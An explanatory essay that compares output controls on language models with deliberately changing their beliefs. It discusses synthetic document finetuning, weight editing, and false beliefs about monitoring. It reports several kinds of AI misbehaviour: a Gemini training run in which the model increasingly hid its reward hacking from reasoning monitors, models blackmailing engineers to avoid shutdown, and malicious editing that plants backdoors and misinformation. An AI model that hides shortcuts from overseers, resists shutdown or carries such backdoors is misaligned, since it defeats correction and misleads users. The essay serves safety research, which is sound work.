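# Changing what AI models believe as an alternative to controlling their outputs

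## What output controls and belief changes each alter

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage should continue. A model can give out dangerous instructions or assert falsehoods, and it can take harmful actions when it has access to other software. Developers mostly address these harms at the point where they would appear, by blocking certain answers, training the model to decline certain requests, and penalizing bad answers during training. These are forms of output-level control, meaning safeguards that act on a model's answers or actions.

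In belief modification, the developer deliberately changes what the model takes to be true, or the reasons it draws on, and expects its behaviour to change as a result. For instance, a model with wrong information about making a poison would be little use to a poisoner even if it no longer refused to help. Judging how far this approach differs from output control requires a rough understanding of what a model consists of and what training does to it.

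### How a model comes to know things

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets their values. The model predicts text from a huge collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

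A model learns facts from its training documents rather than having them entered one at a time. For example, many recipes in those documents give 350°F as the usual oven temperature for a cake. A model that puts 350 in the right place predicts those recipes better, so training pushes the weights towards values that produce it. The fact isn't written on a line in a file that an engineer could open and correct. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford working on this problem, said in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that a programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the source code, but a model's developers don't know which of its billions of weights to change.

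The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the same weights and turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions. It seems to add less knowledge than one might expect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites studies in which models learned new facts only slowly through fine-tuning and sometimes began to make things up. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning may mainly teach a model to retrieve what it learned in pretraining. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, proved a version of this for a radically simplified model. In that model, pretraining stores the fact, and fine-tuning makes the question-and-answer format a trigger for retrieving it, even when the fine-tuning data never mention that fact. Commercial models have many more layers, so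 the proof illustrates a mechanism but doesn't settle how they work. Still, it gives a reason to expect that a model's answers can differ from what its weights contain.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. When someone types a question, the model uses its weights to compute new numbers from the question, layer by layer, to produce the next piece of text. These numbers, called activations, are specific to the text being processed. Adding a sentence to the question changes the activations but not the weights. Training changes the weights, which changes the activations for every text the model processes afterwards.

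### Filters, refusals and penalties

A filter is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It is part of the product built around the model and doesn't change the model's weights, so if the developer switches it off, the model still has all the knowledge it had before the filter was added.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, but it teaches the model how to respond rather than removing what it knows. Developers fine-tune the model to decline harmful requests, and often devise their own attacks to train it to resist those too. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the first International AI Safety Report, describes refusal training as a way of making models resist misuse even when they hold potentially dangerous knowledge. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent still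 has whatever chemistry it learned in pretraining. In figures that developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten attempts at prompt injection (feeding the model an input designed to get past its safeguards) succeeded about half the time. This success rate measures how well the safeguards hold, not how much the model knows, though any accurate recipe that a model gives from memory after a successful attack was already in its weights.

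Developers apply penalties through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a score for each. In the common version, people rate the answers, and training shifts the model's weights towards whatever earns higher ratings. Because the score is for the answer, the procedure doesn't determine how the model arrives at a better one. A model that stops giving a certain answer may have changed what it takes to be true, or it may have learned that raters dislike the subject. Bengio and colleagues add that the ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong, in which case the model also learns from the raters' errors.

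Output-level control and belief modification differ in what the developer is trying to change and what the developer then tests. Output-level controls can also change a model's weights, as refusal training and penalties do. A method that edits stored facts does not necessarily change what the model believes. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts from a model's internal states or by rephrasing the question. Such an edit has worked as an output control, regardless of what its developers intended.

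### A working definition of belief

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with that claim. Most of the later experiments build on this definition. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, call it loose and note that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense.

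The standard requires consistency, so a model that answers 450 in a quiz about cakes but writes 350 into a recipe does not meet it. Wang and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in a model they trained on documents asserting that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. The model used the cube to solve a physics problem, but when shown a description of each law and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the real one. Under a behavioural definition, it makes sense to say that the model held the false belief in some contexts and not in others, which makes belief a matter of degree.

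*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact resembles a model's ordinary knowledge in how the model uses it, how well it withstands challenge and how it is represented internally. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses a behavioural definition of belief, but notes that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to say that it believes something. Whether a network can have beliefs at all is also disputed. Below, "belief" is used only in its working sense and does not imply inner experience.

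### Routes to changing a belief

Prompting takes the least effort, since the developer only has to state the claim in the text the model reads before it answers. Weight editing makes a small, calculated change to the model's parameters to alter its answer about one fact. Document training fine-tunes the model on texts that treat the claim as true, and is called synthetic document finetuning (SDF) when another model writes those texts. A developer can also choose the pretraining data, for example by removing pages on a dangerous subject so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this last method promising, more so against complex harms such as help with weapons than against simple ones such as offensive text. They also note that it is hard to be sure of removing every copy of the harmful material from such a large collection.

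A change to a model's weights does not necessarily go deeper than a correction applied from outside, so developers need to measure how deep a change goes rather than infer it from where they made it. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Mitchell compared weight editing to correcting a student's beliefs and sending the student out into the world. His group had also built systems that leave the model unchanged and override its answers from a separate list of corrections, which he likened to a notebook in the student's back pocket. Ten thousand corrections on a list interfered with one another less than ten thousand edits to the weights, and the list-based systems also handled the consequences of a correction better. For example, if Rishi Sunak is the new prime minister, then the prime minister's wife is a different person too, and models with edited weights often got this wrong. These were the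 methods of early 2023, and newer ones may compare differently.

### One question, treated three ways

Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both use the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F. The claim is a useful test because it is harmless, the right answer is well known, and the number comes up in many different tasks. Suppose a developer wants a model to treat 450°F as the standard temperature and has three tools available. The table shows what to expect from each, and its last row assumes the belief change fully succeeds.

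| Tool | A user asks what temperature to bake a cake at | A user asks for a program to run a smart oven | A user tells the model to set aside what it was taught and say what it really thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks "350°F" | The model writes 350 and the filter stops it | The program sets 350, perhaps written as 177°C, and the filter may miss it | The model writes 350 and the filter stops it |
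| Prompt that asserts 450°F | 450, often with a mention of the prompt | 450, for as long as the prompt is there | Often back to 350 |
| Belief change | 450, as the model's own knowledge | 450 | 450 |

The filter can only catch forms of the answer that someone thought of in advance. Slocum and colleagues also ask about less directly related topics, such as safety protocols in a commercial bakery kitchen and the yearly maintenance budget of bakeries. The budget depends on oven temperature, which affects how long the ovens last. But an answer about the budget may not mention a temperature, in which case the filter would not block it.

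Direct evidence suggests that prompting a model with a false fact produces only shallow belief. Slocum and colleagues had a model write twenty persuasive prompts for each false fact they tested and kept the most effective one. Models given these prompts used most of the facts in practical tasks, but their agreement with the facts dropped substantially when they were told that they had just learned something false and should answer from what they actually believed. Sutradhar and Roger found another sign of shallowness in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the ordinary version went along with a false fact in the prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. The researchers counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt, and just 9% of the model's responses to simple questions qualified.

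The bottom row describes success, which is not the typical result. Slocum and colleagues show something like it in one document-trained model, whose reasoning acknowledges 350°F as common advice but settles on 450°F anyway. But they class the cake claim as "egregious", their label for falsehoods that clash with basic knowledge, and these were the hardest to implant by any method they tried.

### What the belief is about

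Researchers have tried to change models' beliefs about facts in the world, such as the temperature of an oven. They have also tried to change two other things, and a result for one of the three does not establish the same result for the others.

Some beliefs concern the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a test, how closely its developers watch it, and how models like it tend to behave. Wang and colleagues suggest giving misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) false beliefs about a laboratory's security and monitoring to make them easier to control. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents about Claude itself. The documents discussed a tendency to "reward hack", or get a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, but contained no examples of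 it. Training on them could increase or decrease the model's reward hacking. A belief about the model's own character may affect its behavior in nearly any situation, whereas a belief about ovens affects it only when ovens come up. The model is also better placed to check claims about its situation, since every conversation and every tool it uses gives it some evidence.

The other target is a model's reasons or values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which kinds of training carry over to new situations, after models facing fictional dilemmas had done things like blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. A grader can check which baking temperature a model gives, but no equally simple test shows whether it cares about honesty or has learned to sound as though it does. Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one ought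 to do, among the things their experiments leave open. Even complete success in changing what a model believes about baking would therefore be weak evidence that the same method can give it good values.

With any of these targets, a developer may be teaching the model something true or implanting something false. Telling a model who the new prime minister is adds a claim that fits what it will read later. So does teaching it the real content of its model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave, as Anthropic did in work published in May 2026. The 450°F claim contradicts much of what the model has already learned, and the model may come across the truth again in any recipe. Falsehood is not always an obstacle, though. Some of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues tested concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in its weights contradicted them. But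 implanting a false claim always involves deceiving the model on purpose, and objections to that deception do not apply to teaching it true things.

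## Arguments for and against changing what a model believes

One argument for changing what a model believes is that filters and refusals leave dangerous knowledge in its weights. If the developer has published those weights, an attacker can run the model without the filter. A model trained on wrong information about nerve agents would still give that attacker wrong information. Only experiments can establish whether training displaces dangerous knowledge this thoroughly, but where it does, every copy of the model will have this protection.

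A list of forbidden outputs also leaves gaps when the model is an AI agent, which carries out tasks using other software. Suppose a company forbids its agent to email customer records to outsiders. The rule doesn't cover uploading the records to a public folder or pasting them into a bug report. An agent that believes the records are confidential, and reasons from that belief, has a reason to avoid all three.

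A developer who edits facts also needs a list, however, and *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* argues that this list is unlikely to be complete. In its example, a developer who doesn't want a chatbot to tell users where to find poisonous mushrooms lists the common species, their Latin names and the places where they grow, then edits the model to make each of these facts random and useless. A single missed fact can still give the information away, and the model can still answer questions from a document about poisonous mushrooms that a user pastes into the conversation. Editing the facts also doesn't change the model's goals. A model that aimed to get people poisoned could do so without these facts, by promoting the health benefits of wild fungi and telling users not to bother with precautions.

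Gaps in the list mostly affect methods that change one fact at a time, and training on many documents about a subject may leave fewer gaps. Pasted documents are a problem for any method, but someone who already has a good document on poisonous mushrooms needs the model less. The objection about goals is harder to answer.

### Penalties that teach a model to hide things

Penalties can hide a problem instead of fixing it. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking. If a developer penalizes a model for writing about reward hacking, the model can improve its score by stopping or by leaving it out of the chain of thought.

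Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

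If the 26% rise is a fair measure of how much more the model was hacking, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model mentioned its shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

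The episode is a strong argument against penalizing written reasoning, and Google cites it as a reason not to. It is a weaker argument for changing beliefs, because a developer can avoid the problem by not penalizing the reasoning, and a filter that plays no part in training gives the model no incentive to hide anything. Document training could also cause a model to say one thing and do another, if it learned to repeat a claim without relying on it.

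Even if developers leave a model's written reasoning alone, it may not stay informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Models with better pretraining needed written reasoning less, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over it. These two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will become harder as models grow more intelligent. Developers will then need other safeguards, and candidates include belief modification and monitoring a model's actions or activations.

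### Four proposed uses

Wang and colleagues propose four uses for belief modification:

- **Research models.** Researchers sometimes make a model misaligned on purpose, to study how misalignment arises and how dangerous it is. They could choose what such a model believes about itself and its situation.
- **Unlearning.** Developers could overwrite a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors, which would frustrate people who want to misuse it.
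- **Test scenarios.** Developers could implant beliefs that lead a misaligned model to give itself away under test.
- **Beliefs about deployment.** As mentioned earlier, developers could mislead a misaligned model about the conditions it works under.

These uses have different requirements. Training for unlearning or control must not make the model worse at its job, because people will go on using it. Some loss of ability is acceptable in a research model or a test. The model doesn't need to hold false beliefs about deployment as firmly as the others. Wang and colleagues note that making it more uncertain about its situation is enough.

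Unlearning is mainly a defence against human users. If it works, it protects against them whatever the model's aims are. The other uses of changing beliefs concern models that may have bad aims, and for those models it is less obvious that a belief is the right thing to change.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has the chance to do something harmful. It gains 10 if nobody detects the act and loses 20 if somebody does. Abstaining is worth 0. If *p* is the agent's estimate of the chance of detection, the expected value of acting is

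10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

If an agent gains 10 by acting undetected and loses 20 if detected, its expected gain from acting is positive only if *p*, its estimate of the chance of detection, is below 1/3. With an estimate of 0.1, it expects to gain 7, so it acts. If training raises the estimate to 0.6, it expects to lose 8, so it abstains. Real models may not weigh outcomes this neatly, but the example shows how changing a belief can change behavior.

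The change in belief doesn't have to be complete. Any estimate above 1/3 deters this agent, so uncertainty can be enough. But the threshold rises with the gain from the act, so a false belief that prevents a small offence can fail to prevent a more tempting one. If the gain were 40 instead of 10, the agent would act at any estimate below 2/3, and an agent with the implanted estimate of 0.6 would expect to gain 4.

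The agent also still has its motive. If the true chance of detection is 0.1 and the agent finds this out, the act's expected value goes back to 7 and the act is worthwhile again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent on a long task might find information that points to the truth, reason about it and drop the implanted belief. An agent that breaks a few minor rules without any reaction has some evidence of how closely people are watching.

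Two alternatives would be more robust. The developer could improve the monitoring until it catches 60% of such acts, and then tell the agent so. The agent would make the same calculation and abstain, but what it learned later would tend to confirm the belief. Or training could change what the agent cares about. If the agent valued the harm to others at −15, acting would be worth −5 even with no chance of detection, and no discovery about the monitoring would change its decision. But such a change of values is harder to produce and verify. For example, training on examples close to a test can improve the test score without changing much else.

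Another drawback of false beliefs about detection is that they make a bad motive harder to see. An agent that refrains from misbehaving because it expects to be caught looks just like one that has no wish to misbehave. Test scenarios make a bad motive easier to see, because they give the agent a chance to act on it. A developer who used both on the same model would have to keep track of which behaviour reflected the model's aims and which reflected its expectation of being caught.

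Changing a model's beliefs is a good approach when the harm depends on the knowledge itself, as with a recipe for poison. When the harm comes from the model's own aims, a false belief only delays it. The delay may still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to find and fix the problem.

### The dispute over deceiving models

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the whole approach after Wang and colleagues published their work in April 2025. Kulveit argued that deliberately misleading models creates adversarial dynamics between models and their developers, makes the models more paranoid and distressed, and is brittle. Kulveit illustrated the brittleness with the example of party members in Soviet Russia, who learned the propaganda in *Pravda* and repeated it in the appropriate settings but probably did not truly believe it. A model might likewise give the implanted answer while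 some deeper part of it kept track of which documents sounded synthetic.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the study, replied that the worries about adversarial dynamics and distress apply much less to models that stay in the laboratory than to models in wide public use. For public models, Marks recommended using the technique cautiously and telling the model about it, though not necessarily revealing which beliefs were false. Marks compared this to a virology professor announcing on the first day that the course contains some false information, so that any student who tries to build a bioweapon is more likely to fail or set off an alarm. Marks thought that most people wouldn't consider this much of a violation, and that students would still trust the professor about everything else.

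Marks and Kulveit agreed that experiments would have to settle whether implanted beliefs are brittle. Marks noted that the models in the study kept their implanted beliefs even after being told about the technique. Later work, however, found that implanted facts don't always withstand such scrutiny. Kulveit pointed to models that developers had trained to deny having goals or self-awareness. Users can sometimes lead these models to doubt what they were trained to say, and Kulveit expected such doubts to become more common as models get better at examining their own thinking.

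They disagreed more about whether developers can keep research models and production models separate. In experiments on how models deceive their trainers, researchers want the model to believe it is in real use. If developers disclosed the technique only to production models, a model could guess whether it was in an experiment by checking for a disclosure, which would make the results less trustworthy. Kulveit argued that if the model couldn't tell, any distrust it had learned in experiments might carry over to real use.

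Marks gave two reasons for drawing the line anyway. A production model runs in far more copies, so deceiving it would go against the preferences of many more instances. Developers may also need a channel that a deployed model trusts, for example so that it believes they will keep their side of a deal. But Marks was unsure how well the line would work in practice, because laboratories already tell models many false things during testing, and a deployed model may suspect that it is being tested.

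Kulveit replied that disclosure would make matters worse. Models have to cope with the lies that pretraining data and users' messages inevitably contain, but developers choose fine-tuning material carefully and use it to guide the model, so it is about as close as a model gets to trusted instruction. A developer who admits to lying in fine-tuning is telling the model that even its most trusted source is corrupt. The model might then distrust everything, or reason in unpredictable ways about which messages to believe. Kulveit's case rested less on the models' preferences than on the moral reasons not to lie and the practical reasons to be known as someone who doesn't.

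Marks then asked whether a narrower disclosure would damage the model's trust on other subjects. The developer could say that it had added false virology textbooks to the training data and had not deliberately added anything else misleading. The answer depends largely on whether the model has any reason to believe the second half of that statement. A virology student can ask other people whether the professor is honest, but a model has fewer independent sources, and the assurance comes from the developer that wrote the false textbooks.

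The virology case is also the easiest one for disclosure. A model can know that its virology is unreliable and still not know the correct answer, so being honest about the method costs the developer little. Beliefs about detection are different, because there the deception does the work. In the worked example, suppose the agent suspects that its estimate of 0.6 is a plant and that the real figure is 0.1. If it gives this suspicion a probability *r*, its overall estimate is

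0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r* = 0.6 − 0.5*r*

This falls below 1/3 once *r* exceeds about 0.53, so an agent with only a mild suspicion would still abstain. Disclosure therefore wouldn't necessarily make the deterrent ineffective.

But the same suspicion weakens honest warnings. Suppose the monitoring catches 60% of such acts and the developer says so, but the agent thinks it 60% likely that this is another lie. The agent then puts the chance of detection at 30%, expects to gain 1 and goes ahead. A developer with a reputation for lying to its models could fail to deter one even when its warning was true. This is the most practical form of Kulveit's worry, and it applies whether or not models can feel distress.

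### Whether capable models would notice

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a 2026 post, extends the worry to documents meant to give models a good character. It mainly criticizes *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. They found that discussion of AI in the training data contributes to misalignment. One response is to add large numbers of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that the model will identify with those systems.

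*Alignment pretraining could backfire* accepts that alignment pretraining may work for moderately capable models, but warns that it could be dangerous for models with high situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what they are and how their developers made them. Real authors never refer to the synthetic stories and articles elsewhere in the training data, and language models are very good at working out where a text comes from. The post also cites evidence that models learn to judge a document's quality and absorb its contents accordingly. A model that recognized a mass of fabricated documents would need some explanation for why they were there. It could find one in fiction about children who rebel when they discover that their parents raised them on a false picture of the world. The training data would also include many real discussions about controlling AI, which fit that story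 well. A model that identified with the children might be inclined to scheme against its makers.

The post is explicitly speculative, and one critic pointed out in reply that there is no empirical evidence for models turning paranoid in this way. The critic argued that a model with a good starting character is less likely to resent its training than one that acquires its character later. The critic also saw no need for deception, because developers can tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and cited a finding by Slocum and colleagues that the apparent reliability of a document's source makes little or no difference to how well document training works.

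The post's author welcomed the idea of telling the model but was less reassured by the findings on reliability. Slocum and colleagues trained on about 20 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), while alignment pretraining used 11 billion, about 550 times as many. The author knew of no good study of how that much synthetic data affects a model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge look different inside the model from genuine knowledge. The author suggested that stories about well-behaved AI might stand out in the same way in a larger model with a more tightly connected picture of the world.

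Another reply argued that a model could resent the documents only if it were situationally aware while reading them, which seemed unlikely so early in training, or if it recalled them in detail afterwards. By then it would have trained on many kinds of synthetic documents, including ones that teach ordinary skills, and would have no particular reason to single these out. The author agreed about these conditions but expected a model to care more about documents that misrepresent the world than about practice exercises.

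No one in the exchange had an experiment that could settle the disagreement, and the author conceded that both the evidence and the conceptual argument were weak. Both sides favour telling the model what the documents are for, which narrows the disagreement. Other proposals were to ask the current model for its consent to changes in its training, and to give extra weight to real documents that encourage cooperation, though there may be too few of these documents. The author preferred honest training data and gave Anthropic's constitution for Claude as an example, because it sets out ethical principles without trying to change what Claude believes about the world.

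That preference still allows part of the original proposal. A developer can tell the model that a story about a well-behaved AI is fiction and still hope the model will learn from it, as people learn from novels. A false claim about the monitoring is less likely to work if the developer tells the model it is false.

### Malicious editing

Anyone with access to a model's weights, including people who mean harm, can change its beliefs. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have largely overlooked this risk in weight editing and related methods. The tools are free and come with example code, so an attacker needs little expertise. Edits also take little computation. One method can edit ten facts in a model with seven billion parameters in under seven seconds, once the attacker has trained a helper network to calculate the changes. Edits are hard to notice because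 a good one changes the model's answers on its target and leaves most other behaviour the same.

Youssef and colleagues collect attacks that do more than insert false facts. Researchers have used editing to insert backdoors, which make a model behave differently when a trigger phrase appears. A bank that used such a model to assess loans might approve any application containing the phrase. One method needed only 15 examples and two minutes, and the backdoor survived further fine-tuning. In other experiments, inserting a single biased sentence made a model more biased in general, and editing in one unethical response led a model to give unethical responses on unrelated topics. Researchers have also implanted medical misinformation, such as the claim that boiled garlic water cures COVID-19. When the edited models talked with unedited ones, the false claims spread to the unedited models.

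An attacker could distribute an edited model through the public sites where developers share weights. Youssef and colleagues imagine someone uploading a model that summarizes the news well, as advertised, but has also been edited to favour a political view. The sites don't check whether a model was trained the way its uploader says. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* recounts a demonstration called PoisonGPT, in which researchers edited a falsehood into a model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a leading site of this kind. Nobody detected it until the researchers told the company. The people most exposed may never use the model themselves. They might read an article by a journalist who did, with no way of knowing where a false claim came from.

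One objection is that editing damages models too much to be useful to an attacker. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that with most editing methods, even a few dozen edits can compromise a model's safety, as measured by its tendency to produce toxic or untruthful text. Youssef and colleagues answer that later versions of the methods have fixed much of the damage. On the evidence of the early methods, weight editing suits attackers better than developers, because an attacker may need only one edit, whereas a developer who wanted to make a model safe by correcting its beliefs might need thousands.

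Another objection is that most people use commercial chatbots, whose developers don't release the weights. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organizations with private data often prefer models they can run on their own machines, and that an employee with access to the weights could edit a commercial model. They also reject the suggestion that, since ordinary models already contain biases and errors, editing adds nothing new. Many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a targeted edit may not produce.

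Attackers can use these tools whether or not developers adopt them, so none of this counts against belief modification as a safety method, but it does affect which protections to build. Youssef and colleagues want hosting sites to verify how uploaders made their models, and suggest models that stop working properly if someone edits them without a private key. Researchers have also trained classifiers to detect edited facts from a model's internal states, which work well for some editing methods and poorly for others. Better detectors would help users find malicious edits, but they might also help a capable model, or anyone else with access to its internal states, find false beliefs that its developer planted for safety.

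## Whether a neural network has beliefs that can be edited

A developer can change a model's beliefs only if the model has some. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to AI systems is controversial. For editing, the most important disagreement among philosophers is whether a belief is a pattern in a system's behavior or an internal state that produces the pattern.

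### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will do what its makers intended, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

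For Dennett, a system believes a claim if we can best predict its behaviour by treating it as believing that claim, and believing requires nothing more. A chess program that doesn't take a knight because doing so would lose a rook believes, in this sense, that taking the knight would lose the rook.

One objection is that this account lets almost anything have beliefs. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and the lectern will stay put. Dennett replies that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do. Another objection is that beliefs would exist only in an observer's interpretation. In Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. The later essay adds that observers can choose whether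 to adopt the strategy, but whether its predictions come true is an objective fact.

On this account, a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F if attributing that belief to it best predicts its recipes, its oven programs and its answers to questions. Nobody has to find the belief in its weights. But to edit the belief, a developer has to change the whole pattern of behavior, not just one answer.

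### Belief as an internal state

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the core of representationalism. On this view, someone who believes a claim typically has a representation of it in the mind and uses that representation to reason and decide what to do. A model that could recite a sentence but never reasoned from it would therefore not believe it.

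The encyclopedia illustrates the disagreement with an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves like a human being, but nobody knows what is in his head. Anyone who would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, regardless of what is in his head, takes the behavioural view.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the contrary example of a hypothetical model that is only an enormous table of stored answers. It could act as if it had beliefs on every question in the table, but a detector that examined its internals would find no pattern to learn. Such a model would also be hopeless to edit, because changing one entry would leave all the others unchanged.

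How a system represents its beliefs therefore affects what an edit can do. The encyclopedia compares sentences with maps. If someone changes the sentence "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to say 20 km, no other sentence changes until someone works out the consequences. Moving the peak on a map changes its distance from everything else at once. A developer would want models to work more like maps. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that a network does not store a fact in any particular place, and that many internal routes lead to the same answer. An edit that blocks some of those routes would suppress the fact without deleting it. The post is purely conceptual, but its account would explain why researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question.

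The two views differ less for complicated systems. Dennett notes that a simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank as easily as the heat in a room, so its states are hardly about heat. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would need an internal organization suited only to heating that room. Rich and reliable behaviour is therefore some evidence of how a system is organized internally, but it doesn't follow that each belief is stored in one place where a developer could change it.

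### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) accepts that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but recommends looking for them anyway. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models offered little behaviour to study because they did no long-term planning. That reason has weakened now that models work as agents on long tasks.

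"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

**Accuracy** means that the representation should usually mark true claims as true and false ones as false, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activations) that were right about more than 80% of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

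**Coherence** requires beliefs to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A representation fails if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Coherence alone does not show that a representation is a belief, because other properties, such as being something most Westerners believe, can be just as coherent.

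**Uniformity** means the representation should work the same way across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false in a model's activations differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities. A probe that reads one kind correctly could then misread the other. This condition is partly for researchers' convenience, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to measure.

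**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output. Researchers could take the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", push it towards false, and ask the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model still picks the umbrella, the representation fails this test, because changing it didn't affect the answer. Failures are harder to recognize when nobody knows what the model is trying to do, since an honest model and a deceptive one would both rely on true beliefs, but for opposite purposes.

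Use is the most important of these conditions for belief modification. Changing an internal marker from true to false would achieve nothing if it didn't also change what depended on that marker. However, Herrmann and Levinstein set no condition for how beliefs should change over time, so a model could meet all four conditions and still respond badly to an edit.

### What a correct edit has to change

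Consider a model that is 90% confident that a certain person is a politician, and otherwise takes the person to be an athlete. It gives a politician a 0.7 chance of living in the capital and an athlete a 0.2 chance. Its probability that this person lives there should be

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65

Now a developer edits the model so that "athlete" is 95% likely. The probability should become

0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.225

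The edit didn't mention where the person lives, but the model's probability that they live in the capital should change by more than 40 percentage points. If the model outputs "athlete" and still puts that probability at 0.65, the developer has changed an answer but not the beliefs behind it. Inference should also work in the other direction. If the original model learned that the person lived in the capital, its confidence in "politician" should rise from 0.9 to about 0.97 (0.63 ÷ 0.65). Its beliefs about athletes in general should stay the same.

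Even this small example depends on an assumption. If the person lost an election last week and has just become a professional athlete, they probably haven't moved house yet, and 0.65 may still be about right. The statement that someone is an athlete isn't enough to show whether this is what happened.

### Three groups of problems

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that editing a model is a case of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on a solution. Of the twelve open problems they list, five concern what an edit should achieve, three how to test it, and four the assumption that models have editable beliefs.

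Missing context, as in the athlete example, is one problem with defining the task. Another is that an edit can be compatible with many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed way to choose. More ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the edit would not determine the new address.

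The difficulty is greatest for extreme falsehoods. Hase and colleagues ask what a model should conclude if it believed the moon was made of cheese. For example, it would need some explanation for the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. Nobody can list all the consequences, so nobody can say exactly what a successful edit would look like. Developers who want to overwrite dangerous knowledge with errors face a version of this problem, because they have to decide how much of the surrounding science should also be wrong.

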